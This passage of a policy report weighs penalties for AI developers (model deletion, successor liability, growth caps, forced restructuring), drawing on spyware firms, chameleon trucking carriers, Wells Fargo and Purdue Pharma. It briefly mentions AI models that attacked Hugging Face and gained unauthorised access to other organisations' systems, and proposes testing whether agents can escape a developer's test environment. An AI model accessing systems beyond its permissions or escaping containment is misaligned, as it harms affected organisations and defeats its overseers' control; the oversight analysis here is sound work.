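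Cloud providers and government customers may also hold copies of a model, and a spy or a departing employee may have taken one. An order like the FTC's covers people who work with the company and know about the order. A thief, a foreign buyer or anyone who had downloaded published weights could ignore it.

Fine-tuned descendants are harder to trace. These are models made by training the original a little further, often for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an expert who can compare the two sets of weights may be able to prove the connection. But the expert would need access to the suspected descendant and something to compare it with, so destroying every trace of the original would make its descendants harder to identify.

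Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and the two may share no weights. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to build a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was weaker than the OpenAI model in many ways but followed simple instructions in a similar style. If a court had then made OpenAI delete its model, Alpaca would have kept working. Inspectors looking for distilled models have to rely on training records and on similarities in how the two models answer, which are weaker evidence than matching weights.

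The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would seem to cover all of these descendants if the company still held them. Taken literally, an order against one model could require deleting everything the developer had built since, because developers use existing models to write training examples, grade answers and produce code for the next generation. A judge would probably read the order more narrowly, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that its newest model wasn't covered.

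### Would deletion deter better than dissolution?

The case for deletion is that a successor could not use, and a liquidator could not sell, a model that no longer exists.

How much an order to delete a model hurts its developer depends on the cost of training a replacement. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei said in 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. By late 2026 a replacement run might cost a few billion dollars and take several months. It would still cost much less than the original research, because a team that remembered which experiments had worked would not have to repeat them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of the models it released.

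Return to the invented developer worth $100 billion, which can gain $2 billion by skipping safety work. Suppose retraining would cost it $3 billion, and it would lose another $8 billion in sales and customers while it had no product. Deletion would then cost the owners $11 billion. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected losses are:

| Penalty | Ordered for one in five developers caught | Ordered for every developer caught |
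|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | $0.22bn | $1.1bn |
| Closure, owners recover 80% | $0.4bn | $2bn |
| Closure with deletion, owners recover 69% | $0.62bn | $3.1bn |
| Closure, owners recover nothing | $2bn | $10bn |

Deletion alone would deter less than closure if judges ordered both equally often, though they might order deletion more often because it does less damage. Adding deletion to closure deters more, but the effect is limited because a buyer who could rebuild the models for $11 billion would lower its offer by no more than that. The owners in the third row therefore still recover 69 percent.

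Deletion would cost a developer more if it couldn't easily retrain, for example because it no longer had the data or a court barred it from large training runs for a year. In a race, the delay could also cost more than the computing needed to retrain. Suppose it cut the developer's chance of winning a $300 billion lead from 40 to 20 percent. Deletion would then cost the developer $60 billion on average. Even so, a 10 percent chance of that penalty amounts to an expected loss of $6 billion, less than the $30 billion that skipping safety work was worth in the earlier example.

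Deletion is more useful for incapacitation. If a model is dangerous and no copies have leaked, destroying it removes that danger at once. The benefit lasts until the same people train a similar model, so the order would also need to limit retraining, much as Rite Aid's order included a five-year bar.

Investigators may also need the model to find out what went wrong. When Cambridge Analytica closed, the chair of a parliamentary inquiry warned that it "cannot be allowed to delete their data history". The FTC's order exempted from deletion anything that a government agency had asked the firm to keep. A court could order a developer to give one sealed copy of the model to an independent custodian before deleting the rest. Experts could then study the copy and compare it with models suspected of being derived from it, but the custodian would have to guard it against theft for as long as it existed.

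## Spyware makers and truck operators that reopened under new names

Auspex opened with only eight people from Cambridge Analytica, a backer and a client. Companies that sell spyware, which lets governments secretly read people's phones and computers, also depend on small teams of experts. That makes them one of the closest comparisons for AI developers, but the trade is secretive and most of the evidence comes from a few exposed firms. Trucking takes far less expertise, but US federal records cover hundreds of thousands of operators, so researchers can count suspected successors and compare their crashes with those of other new firms.

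### Hacking Team and Memento Labs

Hacking Team, a Milan company, was selling spyware to dozens of governments when a hacker published its internal files in July 2015, including its source code and customer list. The next year Italy withdrew the company's general export licence, so Hacking Team needed separate permission for each sale outside the European Union. The company carried on until 2019, when a new owner took it over and formed Memento Labs, according to *Memento Labs' alleged spyware use in Belarus and Russia* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025).

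In October 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky (2025) linked Memento to a new wave of espionage. The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems* reports that attackers had probably used Memento's Dante spyware against organisations in Russia and Belarus, though Kaspersky could not tell who had commissioned the attacks. Memento's chief executive, Paolo Lezzi, confirmed that researchers had caught one of his government customers using the company's malware.

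Hacking Team lost its secrets, its easy access to export markets and its name, yet its successor, Memento, was still supplying governments ten years after the leak. An AI team whose models were deleted might likewise survive by building new ones. But Italy's penalty was mild, and it is unclear how many of Hacking Team's engineers stayed on at Memento.

### NSO Group after its US trade blacklisting

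NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, reportedly sells it to governments for $3 million to $30 million (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, after finding that foreign governments had used its software for malicious cyberattacks. The listing restricts exports of American goods and technology to NSO. It does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from dealing with it in other ways, as SpyLedger (2026), a site that tracks spyware companies, points out.

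NSO's owners lost heavily. The company had borrowed about $500 million. In August 2022 it cut about 100 of its 700 jobs, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. In October 2025 a group of American investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, agreed to buy it for several tens of millions of dollars, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. Two of its founders and a private equity firm had reportedly bought it in 2019 for roughly $1 billion, more than ten times as much.

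The blacklisting was only one cause. In the same month, Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. WhatsApp had also sued NSO for attacking its users, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it about $168 million. The judge later reduced the award to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business, so the ban on part of its work probably worried it more than the damages.

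NSO could still make spyware after its value collapsed, and the collapse made it cheap to buy. The Entity List restricts exports, not ownership, so Americans could take over a company their own government had blacklisted. A spokesperson said Israeli authorities would still regulate it, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*. The new owners want to sell in the United States. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, a TechCrunch story from January 2026, reports that critics saw the company's latest transparency report as part of a campaign to get off the list. Unlike earlier editions, the report omitted the number of customers NSO had rejected or suspended over human rights abuses. NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

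Hulio did better than the company's investors. He co-founded Dream, a cyber defence company that investors valued at $1.1 billion in February 2025. A penalty can therefore wipe out the owners' investment in a company while its founder's skills remain valuable, in this case for work less likely to harm the public.

If a state punished an AI developer the way the United States punished NSO, the developer's shares might become almost worthless while its models kept working. The state would then need a say in who bought the company and on what conditions.

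### Intellexa and sanctions on named people

Intellexa, a group of linked companies, sells a rival product called Predator. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned five of the companies, their founder, Tal Dilian, and Sara Hamou, whom it called a "corporate off-shoring specialist". In September it added five more people and the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company that had allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions, according to ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*. These sanctions are harsher than the Entity List because they freeze the targets' US assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks often refuse to deal with them too.

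Researchers at the security company Recorded Future saw less Predator activity after the first sanctions and public exposures, but by September 2024 they had found new servers supporting it. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* describes the same recovery across the spyware industry. Intellexa may have lost customers and bank accounts to the sanctions without outsiders knowing, but the sanctions did not stop governments from using its spyware.

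On 30 December 2025 the Treasury took three people off the list: Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. US officials had described Harpaz as a top executive and said Gambazzi's company held the distribution rights to Predator. Dilian was not among the three. The Treasury told Reuters that each of the three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium".

If they really left, the sanctions gave experienced people a reason to stop working for the group, which closing a company doesn't do. But in its brief explanation, the Treasury did not describe what the three had done. This matters because a specialist in offshore companies could disappear from a business's paperwork without leaving the business. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025), the removals partly reversed the first US sanctions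 of this kind, so other spyware executives may now expect any listing to be temporary.

### How the spyware trade moves

*Mythical Beasts* (2024), a survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped 435 companies and people in 42 countries with links to the spyware trade. Only 49 were vendors, while 95 were investors and 32 were holding companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions*. Vendors often changed their names to hide their identity or escape bad publicity. The Israeli firm Candiru changed its name four times in nine years and became Saito Tech.

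Firms also move between countries, which Sherman, Roberts and Graham (2025) call "strategic jurisdiction hopping". A move can help a company avoid regulation, sell to new customers or attract different investors, so not every move is an evasion. Whatever the reason, moving makes it harder for victims to sue. The Atlantic Council's *404 Accountability Not Found* (2025) lists changes of name and jurisdiction among the main obstacles to suing vendors, along with the fact that many targets never learn they were spied on.

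Investors have kept putting money into spyware despite the penalties. The council counted 31 American investors in its next survey, up from 11 a year earlier, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. Some of the increase may come from better research, since the survey had grown to 561 companies and people in 46 countries. But Schneier, in *Surveying the Global Spyware Market*, notes that the council found twenty new American investors in spyware in 2024, the year of the Intellexa sanctions.

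The Atlantic Council's *Markets Matter* (2024) uses Intellexa's structure to argue that governments should act against the whole network of investors and suppliers instead of one vendor at a time. That approach might work better on AI developers than on spyware firms, because a frontier developer needs billions of dollars and many specialised chips. Few investors and suppliers can provide either, so a state could more easily cut off a successor that tried to restart in secret.

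### Chameleon carriers

In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. Two months earlier, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses that cross state lines, had ordered the bus's operator to stop running, but the company continued under a new identity. Regulators call such firms chameleon or reincarnated carriers. At the time, an operator could apply online under a new identity with the same address, telephone number and officers, and the FMCSA had no process for detecting this.

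GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) tried to estimate how many truck operators had reopened under new names. It compared everyone who registered from 2005 to 2010 with all earlier registrations, looking for shared names, addresses, telephone numbers and other details. It counted a new applicant as a suspect only if the match was strong enough and the older firm had a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a bankruptcy. It found 759 suspects in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Over the six years, suspects made up about 1.7 percent of all applicants.

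GAO then checked what happened to them by the end of 2010. A severe crash here means one that killed or injured someone.

| Applicants, 2005 to 2010 | Number | Had a severe crash | Received a fine | Received an order to stop operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected chameleons | 5,640 | 18% | 6% | 7% |
| All others | 320,597 | 6% | 2% | 11% |

Crashes involving the firms suspected of reincarnating killed 217 people and injured 3,561. These firms were three times as likely as other applicants to have a severe crash, but the comparison doesn't show how much more dangerously they drove. GAO did not adjust for how many trucks each firm ran or how far they travelled, and it included applicants that never began operating. A reincarnated firm may already have had trucks and customers, while many new firms gave up within months.

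GAO also did not prove that any particular suspect was a chameleon. Two unrelated firms can choose the same name, and an owner may register a new company because of a divorce or a move. To test its method, GAO compared older firms with and without a motive to hide. In 2009, 0.58 percent of firms with a motive matched a new applicant, compared with 0.23 percent of those without. If innocent matches were equally common in both groups, evasion is the obvious explanation for about three in five of the matches among firms with a motive.

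These figures cannot show what share of truck operators forced to close reopened under new names. Many of the older firms counted as having a motive to do so had only been in a crash or been fined. They were free to keep operating, so they had less need for a new name. The method also missed owners who used new contact details and a relative's name.

### Why detection did not lead to enforcement

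After the Sherman crash, the FMCSA began checking every new bus company and household mover that applied to carry passengers or goods for hire. Six specialists examined 5,777 applications in under three years. They rejected 1,408, and 594 applicants withdrew. Another 527 movers switched to applying as freight carriers, which the agency did not check, and officials suspected that some had done so to avoid scrutiny. Freight carriers made up 94 percent of the companies that GAO suspected of reopening under new names.

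Timing mattered as much as staffing, because a for-hire firm had to satisfy the FMCSA that it was fit to operate before it received its operating authority, but afterwards the agency had to prove that the firm was a chameleon. By 2012, officials in the southern states were spending six to twelve months on cases that had once taken three to six weeks. The fine for evading the rules started at $200, less than the $300 application fee, but FMCSA officials worried that very large fines would encourage more firms to become chameleons to avoid paying.

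The government wrote rules to address many of these faults. In 2012 the FMCSA gained a national procedure for linking old and new firms, and Congress prohibited operators from using shared owners, managers or family members to conceal a bad record. In February 2016 the agency extended its checks to all new applicants, according to GAO. A firm that defies an order issued under the new procedure can now face penalties of up to $29,980 a day.

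Yet *Chameleon Carriers* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm Benesch, describes enforcement up to June 2026 as "essentially nonexistent". FreightWaves' *Has FMCSA's Decade-Old Chameleon Carrier System Been Running on Autopilot?* found that a November 2025 Department of Transportation memo proposed a system to catch chameleons without mentioning that Congress had provided $3.5 million for a very similar one in 2012. Overdrive's *Chameleon carriers* reports that the FMCSA has about 350 investigators for more than 700,000 carriers.

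Two events in 2026 drew public attention back to the problem. In February a truck crash in Indiana killed four people. *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers*, published by Harriet Hageman's office, tied the truck to a network of carriers with several identities and 91 earlier crashes. In April CBS broadcast an investigation of Super Ego, a trucking network that it linked to 26 registration numbers. The Central Analysis Bureau, which helped CBS, said that chameleon carriers were four times as likely as other carriers to crash. The bureau sells screening services, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its figure is not far from GAO's.

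The FMCSA then tightened registration with Motus, a new system launched in May 2026 that has stronger identity checks. The old system required only an email address, a name and a physical address, according to CDLLife's *FMCSA says new Motus system will use biometrics to fight chameleon carriers*. From April to September, the department's inspector general referred 20 trucking and bus cases for criminal or civil prosecution, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*. Some of those cases were for other frauds, such as false inspection records, so fewer than 20 involved chameleon carriers.

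Congress is also considering the SAFE Act, which would require a study of chameleon carriers and an automated tool for spotting them, closely resembling the screening method that GAO recommended in 2012 and the FMCSA began testing in 2013. The REVOKE Act would do more to change what happens after detection. It would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain registration numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

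### Screening new AI developers

To copy the trucking checks, a government would first need to register AI developers or require a licence before a large training run. Applicants would name their owners, directors, senior researchers, main investors and computing suppliers, and say where any existing weights came from. The regulator could then compare these details with those of developers it had closed or barred. Because few companies can train frontier models, a small team of investigators could examine every application, which the FMCSA has never had the staff to do.

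However, false matches would be more common in AI than in trucking because AI researchers change employers often. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. GAO's motive test would help, because a shared employee would count only if the earlier company was under a penalty. Even then, after a large developer closed, almost every rival would soon employ some of its staff. The regulator would do better to look for whole teams, for example by investigating any company that drew a quarter of its researchers from the closed developer, and any company that held the developer's model weights.

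A check on new companies would miss staff who joined existing ones, as most of Andersen's audit teams did. Licensed developers would have to report when they hired a large part of the team from a rival that had been shut down. Some applicants would also try to avoid the checks, as the movers may have done by applying as freight carriers. An AI company could say that it only fine-tuned other people's models, or keep each training run just below the threshold for a licence. Cloud companies could help catch this by reporting customers who bought unusual amounts of computing power.

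The regulator should be able to withhold permission to train a model until the applicant has explained its links to the closed company. If the regulator had to prove the connection after training began, the applicant could finish the new model before the case ended.

### Making successors liable

Under the usual American rule, a company that buys another's assets does not take on its debts. GAO lists four common exceptions:

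- The buyer agrees to take on the debts.
- The deal amounts to a merger.
- The new company is a "mere continuation" of the old one, which in most states means that it has the same owners, directors and officers.
- The parties made the deal to escape liability.

States apply these exceptions differently. In Florida, an owner could avoid the "mere continuation" test by putting a spouse's name on the new firm. In New York, the FMCSA would have difficulty holding the new firm liable if it had overlapped even briefly with the old one. Texas holds buyers liable only for debts they expressly accept. FMCSA officials suspected that some carriers chose where to incorporate for this reason. AI developers, which have better lawyers than most trucking firms, could do the same.

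Some federal courts use a broader test called "substantial continuity", which also considers whether the new company has kept the same employees, facilities and products. The 13 factors that the FMCSA adopted in 2012 are similar. This approach suits AI better because a research team could move to a company with entirely different owners. A law for AI developers would also need to consider model weights, training data and unpublished methods, and apply even if the staff resigned and no one bought anything. It would have to specify which duties pass to the successor. Unpaid fines and damages are the obvious ones, but a court order to stop a dangerous line of research may matter more.

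Deterrence would also be stronger if liability followed the business to its buyer. Suppose a buyer would pay $80 billion for the hypothetical developer's business, but expects $30 billion of claims to emerge after the sale. If the buyer were liable for those claims, it would offer only $50 billion, and the owners would recover 50 percent of the business's value instead of 80 percent. With a 10 percent chance of detection, and closure in one of every five detected cases, their expected loss would rise from $0.4 billion to $1 billion. That is still half of the $2 billion they could gain by cutting corners.

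Making a new owner or employer liable for a closed company's debts can deter responsible firms from stepping in. Andersen's competitors refused to buy the whole firm partly because they feared its Enron liabilities. If hiring a closed AI developer's safety researchers carried similar liability, careful employers might refuse to take them, while less careful or foreign ones might still do so. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by exempting individual hires and letting a regulator approve larger moves in advance if the new employer accepted any safety orders.

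### Penalties on named people

The main argument for penalties that name people is that someone like Dilian can change a company's name more easily than his own. In the United States, though, sanctions like those on Intellexa are designed mainly for foreigners. Congress would probably need to pass a new law to bar an American AI executive from the industry, and that law would need to give the accused a hearing and a right of appeal. The ban would have to go further than a director's disqualification like Nix's, covering not only holding office in a company but also advising it, funding it or controlling it through relatives.

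The penalty would also have to reach the people responsible. A trucking firm's owner usually decides whether to ignore a safety order, but at an AI developer the person who disabled a safeguard may be an engineer who isn't listed in any company register. To find out who did what, investigators would need the developer's internal records before the company closed and its staff left.

The Intellexa removals suggest how such a bar might end. A regulator could lift it early for people who left the business, disclosed what they knew and kept away from their former colleagues' new venture. It should publish the evidence for each decision so others can check whether the person really left.

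## Wells Fargo and Purdue Pharma: restructuring under orders

Successors are less of a problem if the state keeps a punished company open, because its staff, assets and legal duties stay in one place. But the state then has to make the company behave differently. US regulators tried this with the bank Wells Fargo by stopping its growth for seven years. Prosecutors tried it with Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin, but Purdue later committed new crimes.

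### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

Wells Fargo's branch staff, under pressure from sales quotas, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The scandal broke in September 2016, with initial fines and settlements of $185 million. Maxine Waters, then the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wanted regulators to revoke the bank's charter and "put them out of business", according to a report by the committee's Republicans. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises America's large banking groups, chose a milder penalty.

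For five years, the Federal Reserve sent Wells Fargo confidential letters about its weak risk management, with little result, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee. Then, in February 2018, the Fed's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The limit applied to the average of the two latest quarters, so a brief rise would not breach it. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

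To have the cap lifted, the bank had to:

1. submit plans within 60 days for better oversight by its board and better control of compliance and operational risks;
2. win the Fed's approval for those plans;
3. adopt the plans and carry them out;
4. pass a review by outside experts whom the Fed accepted.

The order set a September 2018 deadline for the outside review. It also required a later review of whether the improvements would last, but the cap could be lifted before that second review.

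### Seven years of repairs

The Fed announced that four of the bank's directors would leave within the year, although Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* notes that the order did not require this. Tim Sloan stayed as chief executive, a post he had taken in 2016 after 29 years at the bank. In May 2018 the Fed rejected the bank's plans as so "materially incomplete" that its staff could not evaluate them. In March 2019 it rejected a revised version, which contained errors and "illogical timeframes". Another regulator complained of receiving "a plan for a plan". The bank's board nevertheless awarded Sloan $18.4 million for 2018.

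Sloan stepped down that month. Democrats and Republicans on the House committee disagreed about whether the bank was too big to manage, but both blamed its leaders. The Republicans concluded that the bank was no closer to complying when Sloan left than when his team took over in 2016. Charlie Scharf, an outsider, became chief executive in late 2019. The board's chair, Elizabeth Duke, and another director, James Quigley, resigned after the Democrats' report criticised them, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Two Wells Fargo Board Members Resign in Response to Congressional Pressure*. The bank might have started its repairs a year or more earlier if the order had required a new chief executive.

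Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, describes the work. The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risks and checked thousands of processes for gaps. In one branch, a manager investigating a complaint had found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet, because the bank had no adequate system to ensure that staff processed them quickly. A panel scored the work of the executives responsible for each repair from 1 to 100, and those with low scores had to redo some of it. The bank and the Fed took months to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant.

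Scharf's team submitted its plan in 2020 and the outside review in 2024. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after assessing the bank's governance and risk management itself (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Politics may have affected the timing. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that the bank was released from seven other enforcement actions in less than five months of 2025, early in President Trump's second term. But the bank had finished most of the work before then. Michael Barr, who had stepped down as the Fed's head of supervision to avoid a clash with the new administration, also called the repairs successful, according to Bloomberg's *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The Fed did not publish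 the outside reviews, so the public cannot check its judgment.

### What the cap cost and whether it deterred

Bloomberg estimated that the cap cost Wells Fargo about $39 billion in profits, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals and earned its usual margins. In 2020 the equivalent estimate was only $4 billion, according to Banking Dive. Most of the loss came later, when rivals' balance sheets grew during the pandemic and the inflation that followed. A growth limit hurts a company only when it could otherwise grow. In 2023 Scharf said the cap was "not a material limitation" then because of weak loan demand and deposit trends (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*).

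Wells Fargo was worth roughly $300 billion when the cap began, so the lost profits came to about 13 percent of its value. For the hypothetical $100 billion developer, the same share would be $13 billion. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a cap whenever it was caught, its owners' expected loss would be $1.3 billion. That is less than the $2 billion they could gain by cutting corners. But it is over three times the $0.4 billion they would expect to lose if courts closed one in five of the companies caught and the owners recovered 80 percent of their value.

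The cap also hurt customers. When the government offered emergency loans to small businesses through banks in 2020, Wells Fargo had little room under its cap. The Fed loosened the limit, but Levitt reports that the bank had arranged only about $120 million of loans when the first $349 billion of funding ran out. Other customers banked elsewhere. In *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025), Siddharth Vij, who co-wrote a study of the cap, says the bank lost 2.2 percent of all bank deposits because of it, and that many of those deposits went to regional banks.

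The cap did not stop misconduct at once. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over wrongful car repossessions, foreclosures, surprise overdraft fees and other abuses that affected more than 16 million accounts. Compliance Chief 360's *‘Widespread Mismanagement’ Caused Wells Fargo’s $3.7B CFPB Action* dates the violations from at least 2011 to 2022, so many began before the cap but some continued for years under it. Another regulator fined the bank $250 million in 2021 over its treatment of struggling mortgage borrowers (Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*) and found weak controls on money laundering in 2024. Closer supervision may have uncovered problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but the cap itself limited only the bank's size and did not regulate how it treated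 existing customers.

Other banks noticed the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo. In October 2024 Citigroup's shares fell 5 percent after its chief executive gave a vague answer when asked whether the bank was under a secret asset cap. The same month, a regulator capped the assets of TD Bank's American retail business at $434 billion over money laundering. TD's failures had lasted until 2023, more than five years after the Fed capped Wells Fargo, so at least one large bank had not been frightened into fixing its controls.

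The penalties on individuals were uneven. McGraw Hill's *After the Scandal* (2025) recounts that John Stumpf, the chief executive when the scandal broke, returned some pay and was banned from banking. But in 2025 a regulator settled with three other former executives for $150,000 in total, after seeking $18.5 million.

### What a growth limit could cap at an AI developer

A regulator could limit several things at an AI developer:

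| Limit | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train any one model | Training logs, compared with cloud bills and electricity use | Better methods can produce a stronger model with the same computing |
| Total number of AI chips | Purchase records and visits to data centres | Also restricts safety research and service to customers |
| New releases | Public announcements and customer access | Leaves internal models and tests alone |
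| Research staff | Payroll and contractor records | AI agents can do some of the work |

A limit on releases would not have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face. A limit on training would have slowed the development of stronger models, but OpenAI could still have tested its existing ones carelessly, so the regulator would need to combine a training limit with rules on testing. Wells Fargo needed thousands of extra people to satisfy the Fed, so a limit on staff would have to exempt safety work.

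A cap on training computation would be harder to check than the cap on Wells Fargo's total assets, which the bank already reported every quarter under standard accounting rules. An AI regulator would first have to define training computation. If the definition left out fine-tuning, or the computing used to generate training examples with existing models, a developer could move work into those categories. Inspectors could compare the developer's logs with its suppliers' records, but a developer with its own data centres could more easily run an undeclared project.

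The length of a freeze matters more for an AI developer than it did for Wells Fargo. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold each year. If growth continued at the lower rate, a developer held to its current level of computing would face rivals using 16 times as much after two years. Wells Fargo remained highly profitable after seven years under its asset cap because a mortgage from a smaller bank is still useful. An AI developer frozen for that long would probably lose its customers and researchers, and some of the researchers would take their knowledge to companies the order did not cover.

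Shorter limits can work when the fault is narrow. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in an emergency. Regulators barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units. The bank submitted a better plan within months, and regulators approved it. A developer ordered to fix one test environment might also finish in months, but an order to reform its whole safety culture could last for years.

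### Purdue Pharma's two guilty pleas

In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin by misleading doctors about its risk of addiction. The company and three executives paid about $635 million. A conviction of Purdue Pharma itself could have excluded its drugs from federal health programmes. Because the affiliate was convicted instead, Purdue Pharma kept selling to those programmes. It accepted five years of federal oversight of its compliance, and the Sackler family kept its ownership and its seats on the board.

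In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three federal felonies. It admitted a conspiracy that ran from May 2007, the month of the first plea, until at least March 2017, a period that included all five years of oversight. Purdue had told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it was working to keep its opioids off the illegal market, while marketing them to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect. It also admitted paying kickbacks to doctors and to a medical records company to encourage prescriptions.

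The 2007 penalty was too small to deter the owners, since OxyContin sales exceeded $1 billion a year. Oversight also relied partly on what the company told the government. The 2020 penalties exceeded $8 billion, but Purdue was bankrupt by then and the government expected to collect only a small part. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, which the owners had helped create by taking money out of the company.

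### The bankruptcy and the Sacklers' exit

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. Under its first reorganisation plan, the Sacklers would eventually have paid up to $6 billion and given up the company. In return, the court would have blocked opioid lawsuits against them, even by people who had not agreed to the deal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, that bankruptcy law does not allow this.

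The parties then negotiated a settlement worth about $7.4 billion, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025. The Sackler family is to pay up to $6.5 billion over fifteen years, and Purdue about $900 million. People who reject the settlement can still sue the Sacklers. The plan transfers the business from the family to a new company, Knoa Pharma, owned by an independent foundation. Knoa still makes OxyContin, under restrictions and an outside monitor, and also supplies medicines that treat addiction and reverse overdoses. The family may not sell opioids in the United States.

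The Sacklers probably did not lose more than they gained. The Supreme Court found that they withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue in the decade after the 2007 plea, roughly three-quarters of its assets. Taxes took nearly half, leaving about $6 billion. The settlement's face value is slightly larger, but the family pays $1.5 billion at the start, $1.4 billion over the next three years and the rest later. If it spreads the remainder evenly and earns 5 percent a year on what it has not yet paid, the settlement costs about $5 billion in today's money. Money the family invested at 5 percent in 2012 would have doubled by 2026.

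That comparison is rough, because not all of the $11 billion came from crimes, and the family also lost the company, paid $225 million to settle federal civil claims and may face further lawsuits. But the owners had years to take money out of the company before they lost it. An order against an AI developer should restrict payments to its owners and transfers of model weights from the start.

### Compulsory conversion to a public benefit corporation

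*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes a restructuring that states could impose without waiting for the federal government. After a conviction or a deferred prosecution agreement, a state would require the company to do all its business there through a public benefit corporation, usually a new subsidiary. The charter would state a purpose that addresses the harm the company had caused, set measurable commitments, require public reporting, and give powers to a monitor or the state's attorney general.

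One of the article's invented examples is Driven Motors, an AI company that lies about the safety of its self-driving software. Its charter could require it to publish data on incidents, pay for independent safety research and meet standards stricter than the federal minimum. The article's case against fines resembles Noonan's, and it argues for conversion over dissolution because conversion keeps useful businesses running. It treats the plan for Knoa as a model. The Supreme Court objected to the Sacklers' protection from lawsuits, not to the new company's purpose.

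OpenAI and Anthropic already have this form. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has been one since it was founded in 2021, and its models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as have those of Meta, an ordinary corporation. Three companies are too few to show whether the form reduces risk, but it does not prevent such incidents.

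The standard public benefit corporation is weak because it leaves so much to the directors' judgment. Delaware law requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue them for failing to do so, which means the victims of an AI accident could not.

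The article's proposal is stronger than this because the attorney general could enforce specific promises, somewhat like those OpenAI made to California and Delaware in 2025. A charter could forbid OpenAI to test hacking agents until an outside monitor had approved the test environment. A court could put the same rule in an injunction or a plea agreement, but putting it in the charter would mainly add it to the directors' duties.

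Purdue's history also suggests a way around the proposal. Purdue had an affiliate take its 2007 conviction and kept selling through another company. An AI developer could similarly serve California customers through a subsidiary while the parent company trained and tested models in Texas. To prevent this, California would have to write the charter and the settlement to cover the parent's research too, and the company would probably argue that the state had no right to regulate work done elsewhere.

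### Restructuring compared with closure

Restructuring a company makes it easier to investigate than closing it does. The people who know what went wrong still work for the company, which can be required to produce them as witnesses, and the model weights still have a known owner. After a closure, the state would have to track down both. Restructuring also causes less disruption for customers.

Restructuring under orders needs a regulator that can tell real reform from paperwork. The Fed had long experience of supervising banks, met Wells Fargo's managers weekly and could compare the bank with its competitors. Even so, another regulator found in 2019 that most of the bank's progress came "after repeated pressure by the regulators". A new AI agency would have less experience and fewer accepted standards. To rely less on written plans, it could hire outside experts to try to make AI agents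 escape from the developer's test environment, and repeat the exercise without notice.

It would also have to work much faster. Scharf's team took about four years to get from a plan to a completed outside review, and an AI developer would replace its models several times in that period. A regulator that approved one model's safeguards might learn little about the next model's. The regulator could instead raise a training limit in steps, allowing one larger run each time the developer passed its tests and lowering the limit if it failed.

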